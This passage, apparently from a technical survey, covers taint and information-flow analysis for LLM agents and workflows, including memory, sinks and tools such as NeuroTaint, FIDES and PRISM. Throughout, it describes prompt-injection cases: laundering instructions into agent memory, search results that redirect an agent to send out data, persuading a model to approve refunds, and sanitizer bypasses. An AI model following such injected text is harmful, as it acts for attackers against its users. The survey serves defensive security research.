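With the edges for workflow channels switched off, TaintAWI found only 89 of its 496 confirmed cases. Just over half of the confirmed paths had more than five nodes.

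Files are hard to track statically when the program computes the path at run time or an agent chooses it. A cautious static analyzer can treat the whole working directory as one carrier, so that a tainted write to any file taints every later read. This approach misses fewer flows but produces many false alarms.

Run-time tools can be more exact because they observe the path the data actually takes. *Flowsh* (2026) presents a command shell for agents that labels content entering the agent's context and files the agent writes with security labels. In its main example, a user asks an agent to find related work and compare it with a project, and an attack makes the agent overwrite a protected directory with malicious code. The labels let Flowsh block the unsafe write without blocking all writes.

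### Stored carriers and long-term memory

With a stored carrier, one run of the program writes the data and another reads it. A web application might save a visitor's comment on Monday and insert it into a database command on Friday. No variable connects the two runs, so the analyzer must match the write to the read by database table and column, or treat every database read as a source. *TaintRadar* (Rizk, Ben Hmida and Eshete, 2026) calls the failure to follow such data "database blindness".

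Many agents have a long-term memory. As *MemLineage* (2026) describes it, the agent or its host program writes entries to a store, and a retrieval step later selects some of them for the next prompt. The selection depends on the query, so a static analyzer can't predict which entries will come back. The cautious rule is that one tainted write taints every later read from that store. AgentFlow follows this rule when two agents use the same memory object. If the agents are in separate programs, an analyzer would also have to establish that both programs use the same store, perhaps from their configuration files.

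Saving text to memory can also change it in a way that hides its origin. Many agents use a model to condense what they have observed into short notes. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that contains the instruction "resume workflow PM-A011 for future monitor setup". The model may save this as a note about the user's own workflow. When the agent retrieves the note for a later task, the note appears to record something the user wanted.

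In tests with no defense, where the model Qwen2.5-14B wrote such notes, 93% of attacks in a set of synthetic scenarios led an agent to take an unauthorized action. A filter for unsafe content cut this rate to 20%, but the rate stayed at 93% in a second set with more indirect attacks.

Their defense stores the source and trust level of each note as metadata that the model can't change. A note gets no more authority than the least trusted source behind it, and risky actions require a recorded confirmation from the user. When the metadata was intact, no unauthorized high-risk action got through in the tests. The design largely guarantees this result, since the attackers could not forge a confirmation. Still, the method suggests that static tools could usefully check whether a program saves the source along with the text. If it saves only the text, a later reader can't reliably separate outside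 content from the user's own notes.

### Explicit and implicit flow

In an explicit flow, the attacker's content itself passes on, perhaps in other words. In an implicit flow, it only determines a choice. This program has both:

```
1  message = read_email()
2  summary = model("Summarize: " + message)
3  send(team, summary)
4  urgent  = model("Is this urgent, yes or no? " + message)
5  if urgent == "yes":
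6      page(on_call, "Check the inbox")
```

The flow to line 3 is explicit, since the summary repeats content from the message. The flow to line 6 is implicit, since the text of the page is fixed but the email's author can determine whether someone gets paged. An analyzer that tracks only values misses this flow. To catch it, the analyzer must also taint operations that run only when a tainted condition holds. This rule produces many more reports because much of a typical program runs conditionally.

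In line 5 the choice is at least in the code. In an agent, the model often makes the choice itself by naming a tool, and there is no `if` statement to analyze. Cai and colleagues define both kinds of flow for this setting. They describe an execution Π as a series of steps, each with a tool, its arguments and its result. For a source at step i and a sink at a later step j:

- The flow is explicit if a fragment of result_i appears in args_j, either word for word or with its meaning preserved.
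- The flow is implicit if no such fragment appears, but replacing result_i with neutral text would remove the sink call or change its arguments.

The taxonomy adds a third class to explicit and implicit flows, asynchronous provenance reuse, which covers flows that cross between sessions or pass through persistent memory. This class describes the data's route, so a flow in it can also be explicit or implicit. AgentFlow uses "explicit" and "implicit" differently, classifying messages between agents as explicit propagation and shared memory as implicit propagation, even if the memory passes on the exact text.

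The two kinds can be hard to tell apart. In Cai and colleagues' main example of implicit flow, a malicious search result tells an agent to submit its findings to a certain web address before running any code. The agent then calls a tool that sends data out instead of the one that runs code. The attacker's address appears in both the source and the sink's arguments, although Cai and colleagues say the arguments contain no trace of the source. By their own definition, the flow is therefore at least partly explicit.

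### Tracking influence in executions

NeuroTaint, a system by Cai and colleagues, analyzes recorded executions rather than source code. It needs a log of the agent's prompts, tool calls, tool results, memory operations and intermediate reasoning, which it uses to build a graph of the tool calls whose edges carry taint labels. When the agent saves tainted content to memory, NeuroTaint saves the label with it, and restores the label when a later session retrieves the content.

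At each sink, the system looks for explicit flow first, in four ways:

1. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source text during the run.
2. It measures how much of the wording the source and the sink's arguments share.
3. It compares their meanings, using numerical representations of the text called embeddings.
4. It repeats that comparison on small chunks of the source, in case the attack is one paragraph of a long page.

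If none of these finds a match, NeuroTaint tests for implicit flow. It replaces the suspicious source with neutral text such as "No relevant information found" and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. The answer is a prediction, so it is weaker evidence than rerunning the agent with the changed text.

To test the system, Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, data from the source is supposed to reach or influence the sink. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model and took the majority result. They compared their system with FIDES, which relies mainly on source and sink labels and treats a path between the two as strong evidence of a flow.

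| Scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Flow present** | | | |
| Exact or partial copying | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Rewording over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Flow across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Implicit flow | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Other flows | 28 | 27 | 10 |
| **No flow** | | | |
| Source and sink on the same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Content the model could know already | 6 | 1 | 3 |
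| Other controls | 180 | 1 | 94 |

NeuroTaint had a precision of 92% and a recall of 94%, compared with 50% and 54% for FIDES. NeuroTaint's most impressive results are on implicit flow and on flows across sessions, where following paths within a single run works badly. But FIDES's recall may understate what its approach can do. It flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which suggests it wasn't working properly there. Without those four, its recall would be 68%.

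The precision figure also warrants caution. NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the source and sink shared a topic but had no flow between them. If half of the 200 scenarios without a flow had been of this kind, its precision would have been about 65%. The paper also mentions a stricter similarity threshold for "safe-control policies", 0.95 instead of the usual 0.60. If this threshold applied to the scenarios without a flow, the test made false alarms less likely in the scenarios used to measure them.

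Recall fell to 55% when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents. A stronger model refuses some attacks before they reach the sink, but the benchmark still counts those scenarios as having a flow. Static analysis, by contrast, reports the same path whichever model the program uses.

A static tool can use some of the design, but it can't compare texts that don't exist yet or test what happens when one of them changes. It can carry labels across memory by linking writes to reads. It can also add edges for the choice of a tool and report that flow separately from the flow into the tool's arguments. AgentFlow's search for risky paths requires data to flow into a tool's arguments, so it could miss a tool that takes no arguments, such as one that restarts a server. Finally, a static report can name the source that a tester should replace with neutral text when running the program.

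### How public workflows connect models

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) offers evidence on how often these carriers occur together in practice. It covers 6,003 public workflows for n8n, a platform on which people build automations by connecting blocks, called nodes, on a screen. n8n stores each workflow as a file in JSON, a common format for structured data, so researchers can analyze the connections without running the workflow.

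The files contain two kinds of connection. Execution connections show which node runs next and receives the data. Configuration connections attach components such as models, tools, memory and output parsers to an agent. An analyzer needs both, because an agent can use an attached tool that is not on the execution path. In 981 of the workflows, the execution graph contains no model node.

Only 23% of the workflows are simple chains. The others have branches, loops or several separate parts. The most common arrangement, covering 27% of the places where a model appears, has a logic node both before and after the model. Logic nodes include those that choose a branch and those that only reshape data. *From Review to Reuse* (2026), another study of workflow automation, found custom code nodes in 54% of workflows and nodes that restructure data in 52%. An analyzer needs a propagation rule for each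 type of node and has to analyze the code inside custom code nodes.

One workflow in Tang and colleagues' study processes invoices that users upload to Slack. It converts each file to text, and a model extracts the vendor and the amounts. A code node then removes formatting from the model's answer, parses it and standardizes the numbers. After comparing the result with a database, the workflow sets the field `next_action`, which determines what happens to the invoice. The amounts form an explicit flow into the database, and `next_action` creates an implicit flow. A static analyzer can follow both because they are in ordinary workflow logic.

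The study also traced up to six connections forward from each model node to see whether its output could reach an external action, such as sending a message or changing a database. In 27% of the workflows the output could reach an action directly, and in another 42% it passed through logic on the way. Only 3% had a path with human approval, and 23% had no path to an action. The study couldn't trace the model's path in the remaining 6%.

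Each workflow got a single label, and human approval on any path took priority. A workflow in the 3% may therefore have another path that needs no approval. Passing through logic also doesn't make an output safe, since an output parser counts as logic even if it checks only the format.

These figures don't show how many workflows are vulnerable, because Tang and colleagues started tracing at the model and did not check whether an attacker could write the prompt. They also stress that a workflow file shows that a branch exists, but not whether the workflow ever takes it or what the model returns. The workflows they collected are public templates, some of which may be tutorials or demonstrations that nobody uses for real work.

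## Execution, decision and content sinks

What an attacker gains from a tainted value depends on what the program does with it, and so does the choice of sanitizer. It helps to sort sinks into three classes:

- An execution sink runs or interprets the data, as a shell does with a command.
- A decision sink uses the data to select what happens next, such as a branch, a route, a label or an approval.
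- A content sink shows, sends or stores the data for a person or another system to read.

These categories are only a way of sorting sinks, and the analyzers keep their own lists. Xu and colleagues have a related scheme that divides model outputs by form into natural language, structured formats such as JSON, and executable artifacts such as code. They point out that an attacker's command is dangerous as the argument of a tool call but harmless in a sentence describing what the user asked for. However, the form of an output doesn't determine how it is used. The word "approve" is natural language, yet it can release a payment if the program branches on it, and an SQL query on a tutorial page is only displayed.

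Three analyzers' lists sort as follows:

| Analyzer | Execution | Decision | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TaintP2X | Code and shell commands, database queries, file access, network requests | None | E-mail attachments |
| TaintAWI | Shell steps, `git push`, other privileged GitHub commands | `gh issue edit` when it sets a label | `gh issue edit` when it changes the text |
| AgentSecGraph | Commands, code, files, databases, network access, credentials, browser control, external tools | None | Browser control and external tools when they publish text |

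Decision sinks are scarce because TaintP2X and AgentSecGraph look for particular operations, mostly function calls, and `if` statements are not among them.

A single call can also belong to several classes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool called `send_message(recipient, message)`. The paper's run-time system, FIDES, can require that no untrusted data influence the recipient or the choice to send, while allowing the message to use web search results. A static analyzer can make the same distinction if its sink list includes arguments as well as functions.

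### Execution sinks

A violation occurs at an execution sink when an attacker makes the program perform an operation the developer did not mean to allow. The attacker's text may change the instructions themselves, as in code, shell commands and SQL, or only their target, as in file paths, network addresses and tool arguments. In server-side request forgery, for example, the attacker makes the application's server fetch an internal address that outsiders can't reach. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) treats such attacks as classic web flaws reached through a model, and adds template engines, which may interpret a model's output as template code.

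Sanitizers exist for all of these, but they are easy to get wrong. He et al. examined AnyNode, a component of the visual workflow tool ComfyUI that has a model write Python code and then runs it. Before running the code, AnyNode checks it against a list of forbidden names, such as `eval` and `subprocess`. The list left out `io.FileIO`, another way to open files, and a test prompt produced code that passed the check and created a file on the host machine. He et al. recommend using a list of permitted operations instead, or a sandbox.

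They found a different mistake in gpt-engineer, an agent that edits code. It requires every file path to begin with `/tmp/repo/`, its working directory. The path `/tmp/repo/../../root/hacked.txt` meets this requirement, but each `..` moves up one directory, so the operating system writes to `/root/hacked.txt`. The program should resolve the path before checking it.

An application can pass a shell command's arguments separately so that no shell interprets them. TaintP2X flagged Python calls that do this with `shell=False`, but He and colleagues consider these calls unexploitable and count the reports as false alarms. That is reasonable if the developer has chosen which program runs and its arguments are harmless. If the model also chooses the program, an attacker may still be able to run anything installed on the machine.

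Prepared statements have a similar limit. They protect a database when the developer writes the SQL command and the model supplies only values. In an application like Vanna, the model writes the command, so there is no fixed command to keep the values separate from. The database then has to provide the protection, for instance by limiting the application's account to reading certain tables.

In July 2024, MITRE added *CWE-1426*, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), its catalogue of types of software flaw. The entry covers products that don't adequately check a model's output against their security, content or privacy policy. Its advice includes giving the output no special privileges and monitoring it with a separate component. Only limiting privileges firmly limits the damage, since a monitor can miss an attack.

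TaintP2X (He et al.) cites CWE-1426 as the pattern behind the flaws it looks for, but MITRE discourages analysts from assigning that entry to actual vulnerabilities. If a program feeds model output straight into something that runs code, analysts should use the older entry for code injection, as NVD did for Vanna. MITRE notes that many of these flaws look like ordinary injection, except that the dangerous input comes from a model instead of directly from the attacker. This supports reusing traditional sink lists for execution, but it helps less with decisions, where the output an attacker wants can be valid.

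### Decision sinks

At a decision sink, the attacker gets an outcome that the developer allows in general but would not have chosen for this input. None of the attacker's words need to reach the sink, because an implicit flow is enough.

*Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) studies attacks on Jev, a system that answers a developer's question by choosing from a set of typed answers. The attacker knows the question and the possible answers but can change only the text of the request. In one attack, the attacker claims that the existing information is wrong or outdated, then describes circumstances that favor the answer they want. The study uses three tasks: sending a request to a support team, deciding on a subscription cancellation and rating the severity of an issue. The attacker always aims for an answer the developer permits.

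This program shows why a fixed list of values can't stop such an attack:

```
1  answer = model("Approve or reject this refund? " + request)
2  if answer not in ["approve", "reject"]: stop()
3  shell("log-decision " + answer)
4  if answer == "approve":
5      pay(refund)
```

The check in line 2 fully protects the shell command in line 3. Whatever the customer writes, the program can run only `log-decision approve` or `log-decision reject`, and the developer intended both. But the check doesn't test whether the decision is correct, so a customer who persuades the model to answer "approve" gets the money, even if the program takes the amount in `refund` from its own order records.

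An analyzer that uses a single taint mark for `answer` misses the attack on line 4 if it removes the mark at line 2, and raises a false alarm at line 3 if it doesn't. It therefore needs separate marks for execution and decisions, and should remove only the execution mark at line 2.

#### How much an attacker can pass on

The number of bits in an output puts an upper limit on the attacker's choice. If a program accepts n different outputs, one output can carry at most log2(n) bits. Models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the limit for free text depends on the number of tokens and the size of the vocabulary:

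| Output the program accepts | Number of possible outputs | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 2 | log2(2) = 1 bit |
| One of 12 labels | 12 | log2(12) ≈ 3.6 bits |
| Any selection from 12 labels | 2^12 = 4,096 | 12 bits |
| 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000^200 | 200 × log2(100,000) ≈ 3,300 bits |

These limits are upper bounds, because an attacker reaches them only by controlling the model's output completely. They also apply to a single call, so an attacker who can submit 1,000 requests may pass up to 1,000 bits through yes-or-no answers.

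Limiting an attacker to a few bits prevents them from writing a program, but the number of bits doesn't measure the possible harm. In the refund example, one bit is enough to get the payment. Cutting free text from 200 tokens to 10 still leaves about 166 bits, and a command that deletes a directory fits in 10 tokens.

Several defenses use these limits. FIDES ranks output types by how much information they can hold, from a Boolean (true or false) to a choice from a list to free text. According to Costa and colleagues, a policy may let a Boolean from an untrusted source influence an important action because it carries only 1 bit. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proposes a rule that removes the untrusted mark only from values on a fixed list, so a protected sink will reject any other value. The list has to be part of the program, because a list supplied at run time would not guarantee a limit.

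*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) uses two agents. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted data and can return only restricted types, such as integers and Booleans, to a privileged agent that chooses the actions. This is a good defense against injected instructions because a value like "true" can't contain a command, but an integer can still hold an attacker's bank account number. *The LLMbda Calculus* avoids this problem by treating account numbers as too varied for its fixed lists.

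#### What can protect a decision

Because checking the form of the answer doesn't protect a decision, the refund program could compare the request with delivery records that the customer can't edit, or ask an employee to approve payments. However, Costa and colleagues warn that people grow tired of frequent confirmation requests. A developer can also limit the worst permitted outcome. Wang and colleagues recommend that actions return validated sets of labels. In the Codex labeling workflow, this would leave an attacker little to gain because the worst result is a wrong label, but it does much less to protect refunds.

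FIDES provides a stronger defense for an agent's choice of tool. It labels that choice separately from the tool's arguments, and it can keep untrusted text out of the model's context while the model chooses. Suppose a user asks an agent to read the top three emails and send them to a colleague on Slack. FIDES stores the emails in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can then request `send_message` with that variable as the message. The emails' text reaches the colleague but can't influence the decision to send it or the choice of recipient.

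This works only if the agent can plan the task without reading the text. An agent asked to complete today's tasks from a to-do list has to know what the tasks are. A separate model with no tools can extract limited information from the list, but the choice of action still depends on what the list contains.

FIDES's guarantee for confidential data applies only to explicit flows, so an observer may still learn something about the data from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues considered covering implicit flows too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid an agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after a tool that may read secrets. Cai and colleagues limit the amount of analysis in NeuroTaint by testing for implicit influence only at sinks, not at every step of the agent's reasoning.

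### Content sinks

An application can cause a violation at a content sink by showing an attacker's words to someone who thinks the application wrote them, or by sending private information to someone who shouldn't have it. The text may appear on a web page, in a comment, in an email, or in a stored summary that a later run reads.

A web page is also an execution sink, because the browser runs any script the page contains. Injecting a malicious script into a page is called cross-site scripting (XSS). CWE-1426 lists a real case in which a graphical interface for ChatGPT checked what users typed but not what the model returned.

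The usual sanitizer encodes the output so that the browser displays it as plain text. In an example from MITRE's *CWE-1427*, a companion entry in the catalogue, an application asks a model to explain the difference between two CWE numbers and encodes the answer before displaying it. In place of one of the numbers, an attacker enters "CWE-78" followed by an instruction to write a poem about parrots in the style of a pirate. The encoding prevents scripts from running, but the page still displays the poem. An attacker could use the same method to display false security advice.

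An analyzer should therefore treat encoding as a sanitizer for scripts but keep the mark for content. The entry's fix is to check the input before it enters the prompt, accepting only the letters "CWE", a hyphen and digits. This works because the application needs nothing else from the user, but a program that summarizes emails can't restrict its input this way.

For private information, the useful check is on who receives the text. FIDES can label each piece of data with the people allowed to read it. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dana may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. FIDES would block an email that sends the summary to Ann. This policy doesn't prevent prompt injection, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge, but it limits what an injection can leak.

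No sanitizer can remove every misleading statement from a summary of an attacker's text and keep the summary faithful. An analyzer that reported all content paths would flag every translator and most chatbots. A more useful analyzer would report a path when the text goes to someone other than the person who supplied it, or when the application publishes it under another person's name. Stored summaries and public comments deserve attention too, because an agent that reads them later may treat them as instructions.

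### The prompt as a sink

Some analyzers report a problem as soon as untrusted data reaches the model. Psalm, a PHP analyzer, has a sink type called `llm_prompt`. A developer can mark a function's parameter with it, and the *TaintedLlmPrompt* rule then reports any user-controlled input that can reach that parameter. In the rule's example, the value `question` from a URL goes into an agent's prompt. *Comment and Control* (2026) also treats the request to the model as the sensitive sink in agentic workflows.

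There is a good case for treating the prompt as a sink when the model can act during the call, since the program may contain no later operation for an analyzer to find. The analyzer also needs no summary of the model. CWE-1427 likewise places the weakness in prompts that don't let the model tell a user's text from the developer's instructions. MITRE allows analysts to assign CWE-1427 to real vulnerabilities, unlike CWE-1426.

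The objection is that applications often need to put untrusted text in a prompt to do their job. A translator has to send the user's text to the model, and Psalm's example could be part of any program that answers questions. A developer who receives this warning may be unable to remove the path from the user's text to the prompt without removing the feature.

MITRE rates sanitizing user input as highly effective, but concedes in the same entry that a model often can't tell which instructions are malicious. The entry's check for CWE numbers works because their format excludes ordinary sentences. In another example, MITRE adds instructions not to reveal a secret token and claims that this significantly reduces the risk. Wang and colleagues don't count such instructions as sanitizers, which is the better rule for an analyzer because the model may not follow them. MITRE also suggests keeping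 secrets out of the prompt, which solves the problem for that token.

TaintAWI compromises by reporting prompt findings only for agentic actions. Of the 1,033 actions that Wang and colleagues studied, 160 were agentic, while 572 called a model without agentic abilities. This restriction seems the best general rule, provided the analyzer can determine which tools the model can use. An agent whose only tool reads the weather is much less dangerous than one with a shell, so a report should also name the tools.

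### Adding context to a fixed sink list

In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui argues that identifying a sensitive operation is not enough to judge how dangerous it is. The three tools described earlier, which contain the same command-execution call, illustrate this. Cui separates three levels of evidence: a sensitive operation in the code, a behavior in which an agent can influence that operation, and a vulnerability. Establishing a vulnerability also requires knowing who can reach the operation, what privileges it has and whether its protections work.

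AgentSecGraph starts from a fixed list of operations and builds a small graph around each one it finds. For an operation o, the graph supplies the record

C(o) = ⟨R, S, D, T, P, G, E⟩.

R records whether the operation is relevant to an agent, S records where its input comes from, and D records whether a dependency connects the two. T records a crossing from less trusted to more trusted code, P lists the available privileges, G lists possible guards, and E describes the external effect, such as a change to a file. Links in the graph have names like `may_guard` because a check can be present without being sufficient.

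In the scan of 67 repositories, the record's seven fields provided fewer than seven independent measures. The totals for S, D and T were identical, so Cui counts them as one measure. The scan found no evidence for P, and the type of operation determines E.

The results also varied widely by operation. AgentSecGraph traced an input to 84% of the operations that write files, but to only 11% of calls to external tools and 2% of browser operations. It found possible guards for 51% of file deletions and 1% of external tool calls. It thus provided the least context for operations through which many agents act. Cui cautions that these differences reflect the analyzer and the collection, and shouldn't be used to estimate how common vulnerabilities are.

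Cui reproduced 22 behaviors from 13 repositories under controlled conditions to test how reliably a sensitive operation indicates a vulnerability. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting disclosure, and the remaining 20 didn't qualify as vulnerabilities because of protections or restrictions on their use. The selection wasn't random, so the results don't give a general rate, but they show that an agent's input can reach a powerful operation without creating a vulnerability.

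Cui then compared three descriptions of nine other cases, using a list of relevant facts compiled in advance for each case:

| Description | Relevant facts preserved | Guards shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive operation only | 20.0% | 0 of 5 |
| Operation, program structure and external effect | 40.0% | 0 of 5 |
| Full AgentSecGraph record | 91.1% | 5 of 5 |

Much of this result follows from the design, since the two shorter descriptions have no field for guards. The comparison measures how much context each description keeps, not whether that context helps an analyst find more vulnerabilities or dismiss more false alarms.

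Despite its title, the paper recommends keeping predefined sinks as starting points. AgentSecGraph searches for eight categories of operation, which do not include approval branches. In the refund program, it might recognize `pay(refund)` as a call to an external tool and trace `refund` backward to the order records. That trace would miss `answer`, which determines whether the payment happens. The analyzer might also record the fixed list in line 2 as a possible guard, although that list does not protect the payment.

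## Experiments on whether input reaches a model's output

Under the bridging rule, a model's output is tainted if the value of any placeholder in the prompt is tainted. Two research projects have tested, for individual calls, whether a placeholder's content appears in the model's output. Their results could help developers avoid some false alarms, but most of the prompts they tested contained ordinary values, so the results may not hold for values an attacker chooses.

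Consider the earlier program in which a model writes an SQL query, now with two placeholders in its prompt:

```
Write an SQL query that answers: {question}
The user's name is {name}
```

If the question is "How many orders came in today?" and the name is "Maria", the query will probably count today's orders without using the name. An analyzer with this information could drop the path from `name` to the database and keep the path from `question`.

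### PRISM's labels

*Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) is an early version of the paper that supplied the rule for reach(p) given earlier. The title, data and labels have since changed, and the method is now called PRISM. The figures here come from the latest version unless noted.

Xu and colleagues started with Python files on GitHub that call a model. They used a language model to find the calls in each file and generate a plausible value for each prompt placeholder. They then ran the completed prompts through a model, which produced 8,119 pairs of a placeholder and an output.

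PRISM describes each pair with one or more of 25 labels, arranged by how much of the placeholder's content survives:

| Level | What survives | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L4 | The exact words | Fragment Copy, Template Slotting, Keyword Echo |
| L3 | The meaning | Paraphrase Rewrite, Persona Rewriting, Translation, Standalone Question Rewrite |
| L2 | The main points | General Summarization, Evidence-Constrained Summary |
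| L1 | One property, such as a rating | Binary Decision, Computed Number, Category Label, Ranking |
| L0 | Little or nothing | Ignored, Missing Context, Missing Capabilities, Policy Refusal, Mostly Common Knowledge, Unclassifiable |
| L1 to L4 | Varies (the label describes the format) | JSON-Only Template, Non-JSON Template, Behavioral Constraint |
| L1 to L4 | Varies (the model writes something new) | Content Expansion, Code Snippet, CLI Commands |

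For example, a product review that the model converts to the number 4 is at L1. The sentence "You are a helpful assistant" usually leaves no trace in the answer, so it is at L0.

Three language models from different companies labeled every pair. Each then received the others' labels and reasons and could revise its own, for up to three rounds. A label counted if at least two models chose it. The models' agreement had a kappa of 0.77, and it was 0.72 on a sample of 200 pairs that two authors also labeled.

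The labels determine the value of reach(p). Let L(p) be the set of labels on placeholder p, and let N contain the four labels that mean its content did not get through:

N = {Ignored, Missing Context, Missing Capabilities, Policy Refusal}

reach(p) is true if and only if L(p) ⊈ N.

A placeholder does not reach the output only if all its labels are in N. In the SQL example, `question` would get the label Code Snippet and `name` would get only Ignored, so reach is true for `question` and false for `name`. Under the composition rule, a placeholder taints the output only if it is tainted and reaches the output, so the query is untainted if `name` is the only tainted placeholder.

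Doubtful cases count as reachable. The label "Mostly Common Knowledge" is outside N because a placeholder's value can determine the topic even when all the facts come from the model. "Unclassifiable" is also outside N, although no pair received that label.

In 7.0% of the pairs, all the labels were in N. By this measure, the bridging rule is correct for the other 93%, and a perfect filter at the model call could remove only a small share of the taint.

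### What the labels add to a taint analysis

Xu and colleagues then tested whether PRISM could predict real danger. From a random tenth of their data, they kept the 62 files that contain a dangerous sink, such as a call that runs code or a database command. These files gave 353 pairs, each now made up of a placeholder and a sink. Three reviewers judged whether an attacker who fully controlled the placeholder could get content through the model and into that sink. They answered yes for 110 pairs and no for 243.

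PRISM makes its prediction in two steps. It first discards the pairs whose placeholder has only labels from N. For the rest, a language model reads the source code and judges whether the model's output reaches the sink. The researchers compared this with tainting everything and with a single prompt that asks a language model to judge the whole path at once. They used the same four models for both methods that need one:

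| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taint everything | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Single prompt | 58.1–69.6% | 39.1–68.2% | 50.0–62.8% |
| PRISM | 69.7–73.5% | 88.2–93.6% | 78.6–81.7% |

Most of PRISM's advantage can't come from the labels. The first step only removes reports, so it can't raise recall, but PRISM's largest gain over the single prompt is in recall, which rises from 39.1% to 93.6% with GPT-5.5. The labels can also rule out at most 42 of the 353 pairs, because only 30 pairs carry the label Ignored and each of the other three labels in N appears fewer than five times. Even if the labels ruled out 38 false alarms and no real flows, marking every other pair as tainted would give an F1 of only about 52%.

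The rest of the improvement must come from asking the language model a narrower question about ordinary code. The comparison doesn't include a run of the second step without the labels, which would have shown how much the labels contribute.

Tainting everything is also a weaker baseline than the bridging rule, because it reports a flow for every placeholder and sink in the test, even where no code leads from the model's output to the sink. An analyzer such as TaintAWI follows the code from the output to the sink, so its precision on these files would probably be higher than 31.2%.

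The first version of the paper reported a higher F1 of 92.3%, with 24 labels and 9,083 pairs in the full data. In the latest version, the text doesn't match the table. According to the text, PRISM missed 17 flows and raised 17 false alarms, which would mean a precision and recall of 84.5%, but none of the four results in the table fits those figures. The best result, with GPT-5.5, works out to 7 missed flows and 39 false alarms. The table is the better guide because its precision, recall and F1 are consistent with one another.

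The reviewers' answers also show which labels go with danger:

| Label | Pairs | Share where an attacker could reach the sink |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLI Commands | 8 | 87.5% |
| Code Snippet | 61 | 85.2% |
| Template Slotting | 100 | 43.0% |
| JSON-Only Template | 54 | 42.6% |
| Keyword Echo | 108 | 30.6% |
| Content Expansion | 199 | 27.6% |
| Fragment Copy | 149 | 26.8% |
| Binary Decision | 20 | 20.0% |
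| Category Label | 26 | 15.4% |
| Ignored | 30 | 13.3% |
| Paraphrase Rewrite | 54 | 11.1% |
| General Summarization | 11 | 0.0% |

How much of the input survives in the output is a poor predictor of danger. Placeholders that the model copied word for word were slightly less dangerous than the average of 31.2%, and those it ignored were about as dangerous as those it paraphrased. The form of the output matters much more, because programs run code and commands. An analyzer can often infer that form from the sink, since a program that passes text to `exec` is built to receive code. The rate of zero for summaries applies only to execution sinks, and a misleading summary can still do harm when a person reads it.

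The researchers also used the labels for backward slicing, which finds all the code that can affect a chosen point in a program. Leaving out code that feeds only ignored placeholders shortened the resulting slice in 14 of 295 files. The average reduction was 23.1% in those 14 files and 1.1% across all 295.

### Six flaws in OpenClaw

To test whether PRISM works outside Python, Xu and colleagues used OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant written in TypeScript. They went through the project's closed reports of prompt injection and tried to reproduce each attack with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Six attacks still worked. The researchers credit the models' safety training for stopping the others. They took the code from before and after each fix as six vulnerable cases and six repaired ones.

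PRISM classified all 12 cases correctly. A baseline that taints everything raised a false alarm on each repaired case, and a single-prompt baseline made three mistakes. Before the fixes, every placeholder had the label Content Expansion, because the model used the injected text to produce actions. After the fixes, five had the label Ignored and one had Policy Refusal. Xu and colleagues conclude that the labels reflect the effect of each fix.

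That explanation fits one of the two flaws they name. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-27001*, OpenClaw used to put the name of its working directory into the system prompt unchanged. A name containing line breaks or invisible formatting characters could break up the prompt and add instructions. OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10. The fix strips those characters before the name enters the prompt. This changes what the model reads, so a new label makes sense. But a directory name can also contain an instruction in plain letters, which the fix would leave in place. One run in which the model ignored the name doesn't show it would ignore every name.

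The other flaw is harder to explain this way. OpenClaw can ask its user to approve a command and remember the answer. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-22175 Detail* describes how attackers could bypass this approval with BusyBox, a program that bundles many small tools, including a command shell. OpenClaw did not recognize BusyBox as a wrapper around other commands, so once a user had permanently approved one command run through BusyBox, an attacker could run any other command through it. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.23* classifies the flaw as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs.

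OpenClaw makes this check after the model has produced a command, so repairing it should not change how the model responds to the attacker's text. Yet Xu and colleagues report that the patch makes the model refuse. The refusal may be due to how they rebuilt the prompt, or to chance. A taint analysis would place the repaired check on the path from the model's output to the shell, and the flow through the model would remain. PRISM's verdict on this case may therefore be correct for the wrong reason, which matters in a test with only 12 cases.

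### Reading a recorded call through attention

PRISM's labelers judge a call by comparing the prompt with the output, while *Sightline* examines the model's internals. It analyzes a recorded call, which consists of a completed prompt and the model's output, in 0.12 to 0.20 seconds. Labeling with an outside model takes about 13 seconds and costs about four cents for each placeholder and labeler.

The method relies on how a transformer, the design behind most language models, moves information. At each token's position in the text, components called attention heads collect information from that position and earlier ones. Each head distributes a total weight of 1 over these positions. Let a_ti be the weight that a head at position t gives to position i. If a placeholder occupies the set of positions S, the head's reading of it is

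m_t(S) = sum of a_ti over all i in S.

If a head gives the three tokens of a name the weights 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03, its reading of the name is 0.10. Sightline uses these readings as follows:

1. It runs the model once over the recorded prompt and output, without generating new text.
2. For every head and placeholder, it records the average reading, the highest reading, and the placeholder's share of everything the head reads from the prompt.
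3. A logistic regression, fitted to calls with known labels, combines these numbers into one score. For the model Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads, there are 3,456 numbers per placeholder.
4. Sightline reports a flow if the score is above a threshold and otherwise prunes it, which means that it removes the taint coming from that placeholder.

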